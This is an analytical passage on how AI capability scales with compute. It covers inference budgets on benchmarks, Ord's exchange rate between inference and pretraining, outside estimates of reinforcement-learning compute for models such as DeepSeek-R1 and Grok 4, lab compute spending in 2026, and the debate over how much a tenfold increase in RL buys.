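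But the correct answers of larger models were no shorter. On a sum that both can do, the 70-billion-parameter model writes about as much as the smallest one, so it uses some 47 times the compute. Larger models could solve longer puzzles, but there was little sign that they needed less thinking for a given puzzle. This may not hold elsewhere, because the puzzles are very simple and Laber and colleagues studied only one family of distilled models. Adding a list of numbers also takes a certain number of steps regardless of the model, whereas a science question might have a shortcut that a better-trained model could use.

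### Budgets far above the default

Most benchmark scores come from a single, fairly small token budget, so they can't show the point at which more tokens stop improving results. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute tested larger budgets in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They gave six models, from Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 to Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, between 5 million and 30 million tokens per attempt on five benchmarks. They also used earlier runs of two hacking tests with budgets of up to 100 million tokens.

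Every model used the same simple agent software. When the text of a run grew past 130,000 tokens, the model replaced the older part with a summary and continued. It could submit up to 999 answers, though a run ended early if it kept submitting the same one. The model received feedback on whether each answer was right in only half of the runs. Each model made five attempts at each task under each condition.

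The paper describes its budgets as one to three OOMs above typical defaults. For the two software benchmarks, Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro, this is true only of the lower end of the usual range. The table starts from the upper end, as the paper does when it reports gains:

| Benchmark | Usual and tested budget, in tokens | Increase | Average gain | Gain per OOM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
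| FrontierMath | 1 million to 10 million | 1.0 OOM | 11.7 points | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 to 5 million | 1.9 OOMs | 11.9 points | 6.3 points |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million to 10 million | 0.14 OOMs | 1.3 points | 9 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million to 30 million | 0.27 OOMs | 0.3 points | 1 point |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 to 10 million | 2.8 OOMs | 0.3 points | 0.1 points |

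McFadyen and colleagues say that both software benchmarks have little headroom. This is misleading for Terminal-Bench, because its budget grew by only 37% and its gain per order of magnitude is close to FrontierMath's. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain, since the test had 12 problems, each worth about eight points, and the gains varied between models by almost as much as the average gain.

The researchers called a curve flat if it rose by less than one point per OOM over the last doubling of each budget. On HealthBench, all six models had gone flat within the usual 16,000 tokens. On Humanity's Last Exam without feedback, all but Opus 4.6 went flat somewhere between 64,000 and 5 million tokens. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models flattened early, while the newer ones mostly kept improving. No model had flattened on Terminal-Bench at 10 million tokens, and none of the ten tested on a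 set of hacking puzzles had flattened at 50 million.

A run gets credit in these curves if any of its submissions was right, so the curves for runs without feedback show coverage. Counting only the first or last submission lowered most scores, especially on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. In the runs with feedback, the model in effect had access to the answer key. This helped a lot on Humanity's Last Exam, where the larger budget added 15.5 points with feedback and 8.3 without. A programmer whose code comes with tests gets similar feedback, but a doctor asking for advice doesn't.

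The result also depends on how the budget is divided. The researchers compared one long run with ten runs of a tenth the length, again counting a problem as solved if any run succeeded. Splitting the budget raised the solve rate on Humanity's Last Exam from 42% to 61%. On HealthBench, with answers graded as above or below a cutoff, the rate rose from 50% to 78%, although longer runs had added almost nothing there. On FrontierMath it rose only three points, and GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short runs than with one long one. In general, newer models gained less from splitting.

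### Adding the two axes together

A forecaster who wants one number can add up OOMs of pretraining and inference after multiplying the second by an exchange rate. Ord's version appeared in February 2025, in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), as a rule of thumb:

Effective OOMs = OOMs of pretraining + 0.7 × OOMs of inference

The weight comes from Jones and from Villalobos and Atkinson, whose results the essay sums up as 0.5 to 1 OOM of pretraining for each OOM of inference. Ord was worried about laws that regulate models above a certain amount of training compute. His example is a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵. If its user raises inference compute by four OOMs, the rule gives

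$$24 + 0.7 \times 4 = 26.8$$

so the model should perform like one trained with 10²⁶·⁸, or about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The essay rounds this to 10²⁷. A weight of 0.5 would give 10²⁶ and a weight of 1 would give 10²⁸, so the range behind the rule allows answers that differ by a factor of 100. Aschenbrenner's overhang of four OOMs would be worth 2.8 OOMs of pretraining at Ord's weight, compared with 3.3 at his own.

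The essay warns against relying too much on the formula, because the benefit of inference depends on the task and many methods stop working at some point. That October, Ord (2025) repeats the range in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* and adds that gains often level off after a few OOMs, using four in his example.

The most obvious problem with a fixed weight is that the right weight varies between tasks. Suppose an OOM of pretraining added ten points on both FrontierMath and HealthBench. The gains that McFadyen and colleagues measured would then imply weights of about 1.2 and 0.01, respectively. Theory also suggests that the weight should fall as tasks get harder. In the simplified mathematical model of *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), drawing more answers uses compute better than more training does if the task is easy enough and the system can pick out good answers, but this advantage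 shrinks with difficulty.

The weight also varies between models. OpenAI released its open models gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b on the same day, and the larger one used nine times as much training compute. Ruiloba Portilla found that on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained 5.15 times as much from each additional token as the smaller one. On tau2-bench, which tests agents in customer-service conversations, the smaller model gained more. So b in the exchange-rate equation changes with T, which a sum of two separate logarithms can't represent.

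An increase of four OOMs in inference also depends on the baseline, which changes over time. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath in April 2025. Eight months later, GPT-5.2 at its low setting needed about 5 million to reach about the same score. A forecaster who counted tokens from a fixed baseline would record a drop of 0.9 OOMs in inference and no change in the score.

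Even for one model and one task, the next tenfold increase usually brings less than the last. Roberts and colleagues propose a formula that allows for this. They take the Chinchilla formula for loss and add a term for the number of attempts, k:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + \frac{G}{k^{\gamma}}$$

L here measures failure on a task when the model has k attempts, and G and γ are constants fitted to data. If the developer balances model size and data for the lowest loss, the two middle terms together shrink as a power of pretraining compute, F/T^φ. The exchange rate is then the ratio of the two slopes:

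$$\text{rate} = \frac{\gamma\, G\, k^{-\gamma}}{\varphi\, F\, T^{-\varphi}}$$

Every tenfold increase in k cuts the rate by a factor of 10^γ, while every tenfold increase in T raises it by a factor of 10^φ. Extra attempts therefore help most, relative to more pretraining, when a well-trained model has made only a few. Roberts and colleagues fitted the formula to 106 models with fewer than a billion parameters each, on simple tasks, and it measures coverage, so its constants wouldn't transfer to a frontier reasoning model. Its shape is still more believable than a weighted sum. With unlimited attempts, the last term falls to zero and the loss levels off at the limit set by the model's size and training data, whereas under Ord's rule a user could make a 10²⁴ FLOP model match any other by letting it think for long enough.

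## Adding reinforcement learning to the training total

Reinforcement learning (RL) happens before a model is released, so the compute it uses belongs in the training total, unlike the compute the model uses to think when people use it after training. In principle, a forecaster can just add RL compute to pretraining compute, but developers seldom publish the RL figure, and it isn't always clear what should count.

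### Estimating the RL stage from outside

One method is to count tokens. Generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter and training on it takes about 6, so if a model trains on everything it writes,

$$C_{RL} \approx 8 \times N \times A \times t$$

where N is the number of active parameters, A is the number of attempts and t is the average number of tokens per attempt. For DeepSeek-R1, Epoch AI puts the total number of tokens, A × t, at about 2 trillion. With 37 billion active parameters, that gives

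$$8 \times (3.7 \times 10^{10}) \times (2 \times 10^{12}) \approx 5.9 \times 10^{23}$$

This estimate matches Epoch AI's figure of about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, which Epoch prices at roughly $1 million. The token count is the uncertain part of the estimate, since R1-Zero's settings allow only about a tenth as many tokens. If R1's run was no larger than that, its RL stage used 2% as much compute as pretraining, rather than 20%.

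Microsoft published more detail about Phi-4-reasoning, a small model with 14 billion parameters. Its RL stage consisted of 90 updates, each using 64 problems with 8 attempts per problem, for 46,080 attempts in all. Epoch AI estimated from a graph that the attempts averaged about 10,000 tokens, for a total of about 460 million tokens. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, training on them took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Including the compute used to generate the attempts brings the RL total to 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which is still very small.

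The other method uses chip time. Nvidia reported that the RL stage of Llama-Nemotron Ultra took 140,000 hours on its H100 chips, each of which can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second at 16-bit precision. If the chips ran at 30% of that speed, the total is

$$140{,}000 \times 3{,}600 \times 10^{15} \times 0.3 \approx 1.5 \times 10^{23}$$

The 30% utilization figure is a guess based on pretraining. Utilization is probably lower in RL, because a model has to generate its attempts one token at a time, which leaves much of a chip idle. But Nvidia generated the attempts at 8-bit precision, which doubles the chip's peak speed. These two errors affect the estimate in opposite directions, and Epoch AI rounds it to 10²³.

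| Model | Basis of the estimate | RL compute, in FLOP | Share of pretraining |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2 trillion tokens | 6 × 10²³ | about 20% |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra | 140,000 H100-hours | about 10²³ | under 1% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 46,080 attempts | under 10²⁰ | under 0.01% |

These estimates differ by about four OOMs, but Llama-Nemotron Ultra's benchmark scores were comparable to R1's, and Phi-4-reasoning's were impressive too. A high score is therefore weak evidence of how much RL a developer did. Part of the reason is that Nvidia and Microsoft first trained their models to imitate chains of reasoning, many of which came from R1 in Nvidia's case and from OpenAI's o3-mini in Microsoft's. This gave their models some of the benefit of other companies' RL.

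For OpenAI's own models, the only figure is from the launch chart, which shows o3 with ten times the compute of o1. OpenAI didn't explain what the compute axis included, but Epoch AI thinks it must be RL alone, because an early version of o1 on the same chart had one ten-thousandth of o3's compute and still scored around 25% on AIME. A model with so little total compute, including pretraining, would almost certainly have failed at contest mathematics. This argument doesn't establish how much compute either model used in FLOP. If o1 used as much RL compute as R1, which had similar scores, o3 used about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. But o1 was probably larger than R1, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how efficient its training was.

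### The low base

Suppose pretraining takes one unit of compute and RL takes r units. A tenfold increase in RL multiplies the total by

$$\frac{1 + 10r}{1 + r}$$

For small r this is barely more than 1, and for large r it approaches 10:

| RL before and after, relative to pretraining | Total before and after | Growth in the total | OOMs added to the total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% to 10% | 1.01 to 1.1 | 1.09 times | 0.04 |
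| 10% to 100% | 1.1 to 2 | 1.8 times | 0.26 |
| 100% to 1,000% | 2 to 11 | 5.5 times | 0.74 |
| 1,000% to 10,000% | 11 to 101 | 9.2 times | 0.96 |

The first two tenfold steps together use slightly less compute than one more pretraining run, while the third uses as much as nine. A lab that starts with RL at 1% of pretraining compute can therefore report a hundredfold increase in RL while its total training compute only doubles, and then lack the compute to do it again. Ord argues in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that the large increases behind the early reasoning models were possible only because RL started from such a low base.

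Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote in January 2025 that spending $1 million on reinforcement learning instead of $0.1 million was enough for huge gains, and that companies were working to raise the amount to hundreds of millions and then billions of dollars. Epoch AI calculates that, at the price per FLOP implied by DeepSeek's pretraining, hundreds of millions of dollars would buy more than 10²⁶ FLOP, which was about the size of the largest training runs at the time.

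### Why the growth rates have to converge

In May 2025, Epoch AI used these figures to argue that RL compute would soon have to grow more slowly. RL compute had grown tenfold from o1 to o3 in four months, while the total compute of the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year. Because RL is part of that total, it can't keep growing faster than the total once it makes up most of the compute.

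The date depends on the size of the gap. R1's 6 × 10²³ FLOP is 2.2 OOMs below 10²⁶. Growth of tenfold every four months is 3 OOMs a year, and fourfold yearly growth is 0.6, so the gap closes by 2.4 OOMs a year:

$$\frac{2.2}{3 - 0.6} \approx 0.92 \text{ years}$$

Counting from May 2025, RL would have caught up in about April 2026. Catching up would take eight months if each tenfold increase takes three months, and 15 months if each takes five. Epoch AI likewise expected RL to catch up within about a year if the gap was less than three OOMs. After that, the next OOM of RL would take about 20 months instead of four.

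The logic is sound, but the ceiling is less strict than the calculation implies. A lab's largest training run uses only part of its computing budget, so the lab can make that run grow faster than the budget by taking chips away from other work. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development (R&D) compute in 2024, and that training GPT-4.5, its largest model of the period, cost between $200 million and a little under $500 million. OpenAI could in theory have made that run 10 to 25 times bigger by stopping every other experiment. At a growth rate of tenfold every four months, even this would have delayed the slowdown by less than six months.

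The budget is still growing at roughly the rate Epoch AI assumed. Josh You finds in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure from July to September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending is growing threefold a year. A dollar buys more FLOP as chips improve, so compute should be growing somewhat faster than spending.

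Factors other than compute might also limit RL's growth. Epoch AI pointed out that labs could run short of suitable problems first, or find that each increase needs a lot of preliminary research. It also acknowledged that better data and algorithms could keep models improving after compute growth slowed.

### Grok 4 and GPT-5

Two models from the summer of 2025 show what happens as RL compute stops being negligible. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok 4 that July. The company's chart showed equal compute for pretraining and RL, which TBPN Digest's *Grok 4 launches at the AI frontier, posting record benchmark scores* (2025) calls a first for the industry. xAI's *Grok 4* (2025) describes an RL run "at pretraining scale" on a cluster of 200,000 chips, with more than ten times the compute of previous runs.

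People at xAI described the increase in several ways. Palazzolo, in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, reports that Grok 4 used ten times the RL compute of Grok 3. According to R&D World, co-founder Jimmy Ba said it used ten times as much as any rival model, though xAI probably could not have known how much its rivals used. Musk said that total training compute grew tenfold from Grok 2 to Grok 3 and tenfold again to Grok 4, a 100-fold increase overall.

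The chart doesn't support Musk's second factor of ten. If Grok 3 and Grok 4 had equally large pretraining runs, and RL compute grew from a tenth of pretraining compute to an equal amount, total training compute rose from 1.1 to 2 times pretraining compute. That is a factor of 1.8, or 0.26 OOMs. Combined with the first factor of ten, it would mean Grok 4 used about 18 times as much training compute as Grok 2.

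Even 1.8 may be too high, because xAI gave no FLOP figure for either stage. If the chart compares chip time, and the chips did a fifth as much arithmetic per hour during RL, the RL stage adds only 20% to the pretraining total. The one-fifth figure is a guess, but pricing gives it some support, since developers commonly charge about five times as much for output tokens as for input tokens.

xAI also reported that infrastructure and algorithmic work had made training six times as compute-efficient. Someone counting effective compute would want to multiply this by the tenfold increase, for a factor of 60. That is right only for the part of the gain that let the model learn more from each FLOP. If better software made the chips do more FLOP per hour, a count of FLOP already includes it.

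GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released that February, even though each earlier generation of GPT had used about 100 times as much as the one before. Epoch AI attributes this to how little compute developers had used for post-training, the stage that includes RL. They had usually put about 100 times as much into pretraining. With the new RL techniques, a developer could cut pretraining compute roughly tenfold and get the same performance. In Epoch's example, pretraining falls from $200 million to $20 million while post-training stays at $2 million, so the total falls from $202 million to $22 million, or by almost a full OOM.

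To spend the larger budget of $202 million on a model with $20 million of pretraining, OpenAI would have needed $182 million of post-training, 91 times as much as in the illustration. Epoch AI argues that OpenAI had neither enough suitable training data nor enough time for the experiments that such a run would require. Doing the RL on GPT-4.5 itself would also have been slow, since a larger model takes longer to work through each attempt. OpenAI was in a hurry because Anthropic's models were ahead in coding and people had been expecting a model called GPT-5 since late 2023.

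This is an inference from outside the company, and Epoch AI says its tenfold saving is a rough estimate from limited data. The exact number matters less than the order of the models. Ranked by total training compute, GPT-5 would have come below GPT-4.5, although it was better at many useful tasks. Developing GPT-5 probably still cost more in total than developing GPT-4.5, because OpenAI's projected spending on R&D compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

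### How labs divided their compute in 2026

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Outsiders had generally assumed much more. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that some of these models had pushed the frontier of capability. McCandlish later clarified that the figure includes post-training and RL, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong.

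This also limits RL compute. If RL compute had started at R1's level in January 2025 and grown tenfold every four months, it would have passed 10²⁶ FLOP that October, so most Claude models of 2026 can't have followed that path. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov points out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could still be above 10²⁶ FLOP.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, attributes the low totals to fast progress in algorithms. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026), he thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP in one training run. He still regards compute as perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and RL use so much of it. RL seems to belong partly to the training total and partly to research compute, since McCandlish's figure includes the final RL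 run but presumably not the trial runs before it.

Epoch AI also estimated in March 2026 that final runs made up a small share of R&D compute spending at OpenAI and at two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai. It expects the share to be lower at the frontier, where companies have to find out for themselves which ideas work, while those behind can copy them. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Sholto Douglas, who works on RL at Anthropic, gives a practical reason for keeping final runs small: a lab wants to be sure it has the algorithm right before it commits to a long and expensive run.

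Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute and $2.7 billion on inference for customers in 2025, a split of about 60 to 40. Both figures come from press reports of the company's projections, and the inference figure assumes that serving the models accounted for all of Anthropic's cost of revenue. Epoch AI also reports that OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of compute for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget.

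Anthropic has also begun to report how it allocates its compute. It proposed reporting figures regularly in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that during one week in July, safety work took 6% of R&D compute and AI-driven research took 12%. These figures don't separate RL from pretraining.

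### What to include

Generating attempts during RL is inference, since the model produces tokens just as it would for a customer, but it belongs in the training total because the model couldn't learn without those attempts. When the model trains on every attempt, generation accounts for 2 of the 8 FLOP per parameter per token. That share rises when the developer discards attempts, for instance because all the attempts at a problem were right. If the developer keeps one token in five, generation takes 10 FLOP per parameter for every 6 used in training, or 63% of the RL stage's compute.

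Synthetic data is harder to classify. Suppose a model the size of DeepSeek's writes 10 billion tokens of worked solutions for a 14-billion-parameter model to imitate. Generating the tokens takes 7 × 10²⁰ FLOP, and training the smaller model on them takes 8 × 10²⁰. Each figure is well over ten times the compute used in the RL stage of Phi-4-reasoning, yet a count of RL compute would include neither. Epoch AI asks whether the smaller model's total should also include the compute used to train the larger model.

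Including the teacher's training compute in a student model's total would usually be a mistake. If ten small models learned from the same teacher, the sum of their totals would count the teacher's training run ten times. But the total should include the compute used to generate the student's training data. A lab that has an older model generate solutions, keeps the correct ones and trains a new model on them is doing something very close to RL, and its total shouldn't be lower just because a different model generated the solutions.

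Pretraining raises a similar problem when several releases share one base model. Each model's total should include the compute used to pretrain the base, since none of them would work without it. But adding up the totals for a whole family counts the same pretraining run once for each release, which makes a lab that releases frequent updates appear to use far more compute than it does.

Experiments and failed runs can easily use more compute than everything above. A forecast that extends the older trend should leave them out of the total, because the figures for GPT-3 and GPT-4 also cover only the final run, but it should list them separately. If RL takes more trial and error than pretraining did, two models with equal final runs can require very different amounts of compute to develop, and a count of final runs will understate the compute that progress required.

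The right rule also depends on the purpose. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) want a definition for limiting the compute companies use to make AI more capable. They prefer to include too much, since a company under a limit has a reason to relabel its work, and they note that the simplest safe rule would count everything an AI company does. That bias is reasonable for a regulator, but it would ruin a forecast, because nobody has comparable figures for the models of 2020.

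### The missing disclosure

Labs usually keep training compute secret for competitive reasons. IT之家 (2026) reports in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* that McCandlish concedes publishing Anthropic's figure has a downside, but thinks the matter has become too important for secrecy. Anthropic now wants laws for large developers to use a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP instead of 10²⁶.

OpenAI and Anthropic have recently published pretraining loss curves. These don't help estimate RL compute because, as Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, pretraining loss doesn't depend on the training that follows. In *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, Ritchie (2026) asks companies to publish a more direct measure, the compute used to train each model.

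A single compute total for each model would be a big improvement, but it wouldn't be enough for forecasting. Suppose two models each used 10²⁶ FLOP. If one used 1% as much compute for RL as for pretraining, its developer can increase RL tenfold with 9% more total compute. If the other split its compute evenly between the two, the same increase takes 5.5 times as much total compute, perhaps more than a year's growth in the developer's budget. To tell these cases apart, outsiders need separate figures for pretraining and RL, along with the number of tokens generated, the number trained on, the numerical precision, and the source of any synthetic data.

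## What a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning buys

Once a lab has to pay the full price for its next order of magnitude (OOM) of reinforcement learning (RL), it matters a lot how much the model improves. The best-known estimate, from Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?*, is pessimistic. Ord argued in October 2025 that RL compute has to grow 10,000-fold to bring the same improvement as 100 times more thinking. He thinks it has to grow about a millionfold to match the step from one GPT generation to the next. He took the first number from a handful of OpenAI's charts, and got the second by combining the first with earlier estimates of how much thinking it takes to replace pretraining.

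### Two slopes from OpenAI's charts

OpenAI's announcement of o1 graphs AIME accuracy against thinking time and, separately, against RL compute. Increasing thinking time by two OOMs raises the score from about 20% to 80%, or 30 points per OOM. By Ord's reading, increasing RL compute by two OOMs raises it from about 33% to 66%, or 16.5 points per OOM.

Ord rounds the ratio of these slopes to one half. At that ratio, RL needs twice as many OOMs as thinking for the same gain, so going from 20% to 80% takes four OOMs of RL or two of thinking.

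The launch chart for o3 lets him check this over a longer range. It shows three OOMs of o1's training and one more for o3, during which the score on another version of AIME rose from about 26% to 88%. How well the two charts agree depends a little on the curve. A straight line is the simplest choice, but accuracy can't pass 100%, and Ord himself thinks the points lie on the middle of an S-curve. The table gives the increase in RL compute needed to go from 20% to 80% under each assumption, using a logistic function for the S-curve:

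| Chart | RL increase shown | AIME score | Needed for 20% to 80%, straight line | Needed for 20% to 80%, S-curve |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o1 announcement | 100-fold | 33% to 66% | 4,300-fold | 11,000-fold |
| o3 launch | 10,000-fold | 26% to 88% | 7,400-fold | 4,500-fold |

So 10,000 is towards the high end, but it's a fair round number for OpenAI's AIME results.

These charts may not isolate the effect of RL. R1-Zero's answers grew much longer as it trained. If o1's did too, some of the rise on the RL graph came from extra thinking, and RL improved performance even less at a fixed answer length. OpenAI may also have improved its training problems or methods between o1 and o3, in which case some of the gain over the last OOM came from those improvements rather than from compute.

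Ord's other check compares two finished models, o1 and o3. o3 had ten times o1's RL compute, which at his rate should improve performance as much as half an OOM more thinking, or about three times as many tokens. On OpenAI's graph, o1 needs about three times as many tokens as o3 to reach the same score.

o3 in turn needs about three times as many tokens as GPT-5 on GPQA Diamond and on SWE-bench, a test of software engineering. Ord points out that this would fit if GPT-5 had ten times o3's RL compute. But OpenAI hasn't published GPT-5's RL compute, so this comparison can't test the rate. If the increase was only threefold, an OOM of RL was worth a full OOM of thinking. If it was a hundredfold, an OOM of RL was worth a quarter of one.

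### The millionfold figure

To compare RL with pretraining, Ord goes through inference. Let i be the number of OOMs of inference that match one OOM of pretraining, and r the number of OOMs of RL that match one OOM of inference. Each GPT generation up to GPT-4 used about 100 times as much pretraining compute as the one before, or two more OOMs, so the equivalent in RL is

$$2 \times i \times r = 2 \times 1.5 \times 2 = 6 \text{ OOMs}$$

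Six OOMs is a factor of a million. The result is very sensitive to both rates because they multiply each other in the exponent. The last column of the next table shows how long the increase would take if RL used nearly all training compute and that compute grew by 0.64 OOMs a year, the long-run rate Epoch AI reports.

| Inference OOMs per pretraining OOM (i) | RL OOMs per inference OOM (r) | RL increase for one GPT-sized jump | Years at 0.64 OOMs a year |
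| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 | 2 | 1,000,000-fold | 9.4 |
| 1.5 | 1.8 | 250,000-fold | 8.4 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 32,000-fold | 7.0 |
| 1.18 | 2 | about 50,000-fold | 7.4 |
| 1.18 | 1.5 | about 3,500-fold | 5.5 |
| 1 | 2 | 10,000-fold | 6.3 |
| 2 | 2 | 100,000,000-fold | 12.5 |

The rows with 1.18 use the rate Jones measured in the board game Hex. Ord cites Jones and Epoch AI for the claim that 100 times more training is worth about 1,000 times more inference, but Jones's factor of 15 per OOM gives only 15², or 225. This correction alone cuts the millionfold figure by a factor of 20. The last two rows use the ends of the range Ord gave for this rate in his earlier work, and their results differ by a factor of 10,000.

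RL is the slower route in every row, since two OOMs of pretraining would take about three years at the same growth rate. Ord's claim that the next jump is out of reach also holds in most rows. To show what a millionfold increase would mean for xAI, he imagines replacing each of the 200,000 chips behind Grok 4 with five new data centers of the same size, then using five years of the world's electricity for the training run. With a 50,000-fold increase, xAI would need a new data center for every four chips, which is no more realistic. A 3,500-fold increase might become feasible in the 2030s.

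Extending the rates this far is also a problem because the longest RL chart covers only four OOMs. At about 16 points per OOM, six OOMs would add nearly 100 points, so no single benchmark could show the whole effect. And the two rates come from different kinds of work, r from contest mathematics and i largely from board games and repeated sampling.

Ord estimates that by October 2025 labs had scaled up RL about a millionfold while at most doubling their training costs, because RL started from such a low base. By his own rates, that produced roughly one GPT-sized jump, and he doesn't claim that RL has been a bad deal so far. He expected labs to be able to afford one more tenfold increase, which he called "the end of the line for cheap RL-scaling".

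### Long attempts, little feedback

Ord also has a theoretical reason to expect poor returns. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), he estimates that an hour of RL gives a model between a thousandth and a millionth as much information as an hour of pretraining does.

Pretraining gives the model feedback on every token, whereas RL with a right-or-wrong score gives it one result for a whole attempt. If the chance of success is p, the information in that score, in bits, is

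$$H(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p) \log_2 (1-p)$$

A pass-or-fail score provides at most 1 bit of information, when the model succeeds half the time. This falls to 0.81 bits at a success rate of 25% and 0.08 bits at 1%. A single attempt by R1-Zero could run to 32,768 tokens. If each token of ordinary text carries at least one bit, pretraining on that many tokens provides over 32,000 times as much information as the score. For an agent that works through a million tokens before it gets a score, the ratio is a million to one.

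The argument shows that feedback in RL is expensive. It doesn't show that the returns to scaling are flatter. Suppose RL always needs 10,000 times as much compute as pretraining to reach a given score S. If pretraining gains a points per OOM of compute C, then for RL

$$S = a \log_{10} \frac{C}{10{,}000} = a \log_{10} C - 4a$$

leaving out a constant. The whole line is lower by 4a, but the next OOM still adds a points. A constant penalty moves the line sideways on a logarithmic chart and leaves its slope alone. To get a flatter line, the penalty has to grow as training goes on.

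The compute needed for each update may well grow, because attempts get longer. If their length rises in proportion to the number of updates the model has already had, total compute grows with the square of the number of updates, so 100 times the compute gives only ten times as many updates. If the score also rises with the logarithm of updates, each OOM of compute improves it half as much as it would if attempts stayed the same length. This would explain only part of the difference in Ord's figures, where RL needs three times as many OOMs as pretraining (six against two).

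The capability gained from a bit also varies. Much of the information in ordinary text is about which of several equally good words the writer chose, whereas a score on a proof is about exactly what the developer cares about.

Developers can also choose problems that give more feedback. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), a technical report on a reasoning model with 35 billion active parameters, describes a filter that keeps a problem only if the model solves it in 10% to 80% of attempts. Within that range, each score carries at least 0.47 bits of information. The team also capped attempts at 8,000 tokens early on, when long reasoning was rarely useful, and doubled the cap in stages to 128,000. This saves compute at the start, but attempts get longer over the run, which flattens the curve.

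### Better algorithms and lower ceilings

Epoch AI published a reply to Ord in February 2026. It accepts that, for tasks that more thinking can solve, adding thinking often takes less extra compute than adding RL. But it puts little weight on the 10,000-fold figure, because that figure comes from a few points on charts with unlabeled axes, and outsiders don't know the details that might affect the slope.

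Its more interesting objection is that OpenAI had little reason to use RL compute efficiently when it trained o1 and o3, because RL was then a small part of the training cost. Since then, researchers have probably found better algorithms and, above all, better and more varied training tasks. If so, the early charts reflect inefficient training, and the current slope is steeper. Labs have also put much of their effort into new subjects, where progress wouldn't show up in mathematics scores.

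Epoch AI draws its evidence from the largest public study of the question, *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025). The study used over 400,000 GPU-hours to compare training methods, mostly on a model with 8 billion parameters. From one of its charts, Epoch AI reads the slope of the study's own recipe, ScaleRL, as more than twice that of GRPO, the method behind DeepSeek-R1. If OpenAI's slope has doubled in the same way, r falls from 2 to 1 and the millionfold figure becomes a thousandfold. That assumption is very uncertain because, as Epoch AI acknowledges, these runs used far less compute than o1 or o3.

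The same study also contains bad news for anyone hoping to extend a steep line. Khatri and colleagues fit each run with an S-curve:

$$R = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{mid}/C)^B}$$

R is the pass rate on held-out problems, R₀ is its starting value, and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the run has made half of its possible gain, and B sets the steepness of the curve. For ScaleRL on the 8-billion-parameter model, B was about 2, so a ninefold increase in compute, from a third of C_mid to three times C_mid, takes the run from 10% to 90% of its possible gain. Another ninefold increase adds less than 10% of the possible gain. Within one run, a tenfold increase can therefore produce most of the possible gain or almost none of it, depending on how much compute the run has already used.

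These curves predict well over short distances. The researchers fitted one to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their longest run, continued the run to 100,000, and found the new points close to the curve. The choice of formula mattered a lot. The pass rate leveled off near 65%, and the S-curve predicted 64.5%, while a power law, the usual formula for pretraining, predicted an eventual 100% from the same data. When the researchers dropped the earliest data, the power law's prediction fell to 74%.

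The ceiling can change, sometimes with very little extra compute. In one comparison, calculating the model's last layer at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Allowing about 32,000 tokens per attempt instead of 14,000 slowed early progress but also raised the ceiling. A larger model, Llama 4 Scout, beat the 8-billion-parameter model's result with a sixth of the RL compute. Some methods looked better in short runs but worse in long ones, so a lab can't choose a method by its early results alone.

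This suggests that OpenAI's line over four OOMs probably joins several S-curves rather than following a single long one, with changes to the model, the problems or the answer length each time the gains began to fade. Microsoft AI has described doing something similar. Its models' accuracy in mathematics and coding rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training steps, for thousands of steps. During that time, the team raised the token limit, swapped in newer base models, and several times restarted from a fresh model trained to imitate the best attempts so far, in some cases because training had collapsed. The slope of the finished chart therefore reflects the team's changes as well as the added compute.

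### Problems that more thinking doesn't reach

An exchange rate between RL and thinking assumes that either can replace the other. According to Epoch AI, that assumption fails for many tasks, including many of those METR uses to test agents, because the earlier model couldn't do them however long it thought. AIME scores can't show this limit, since o1 already solved some of the problems at the start of both graphs.

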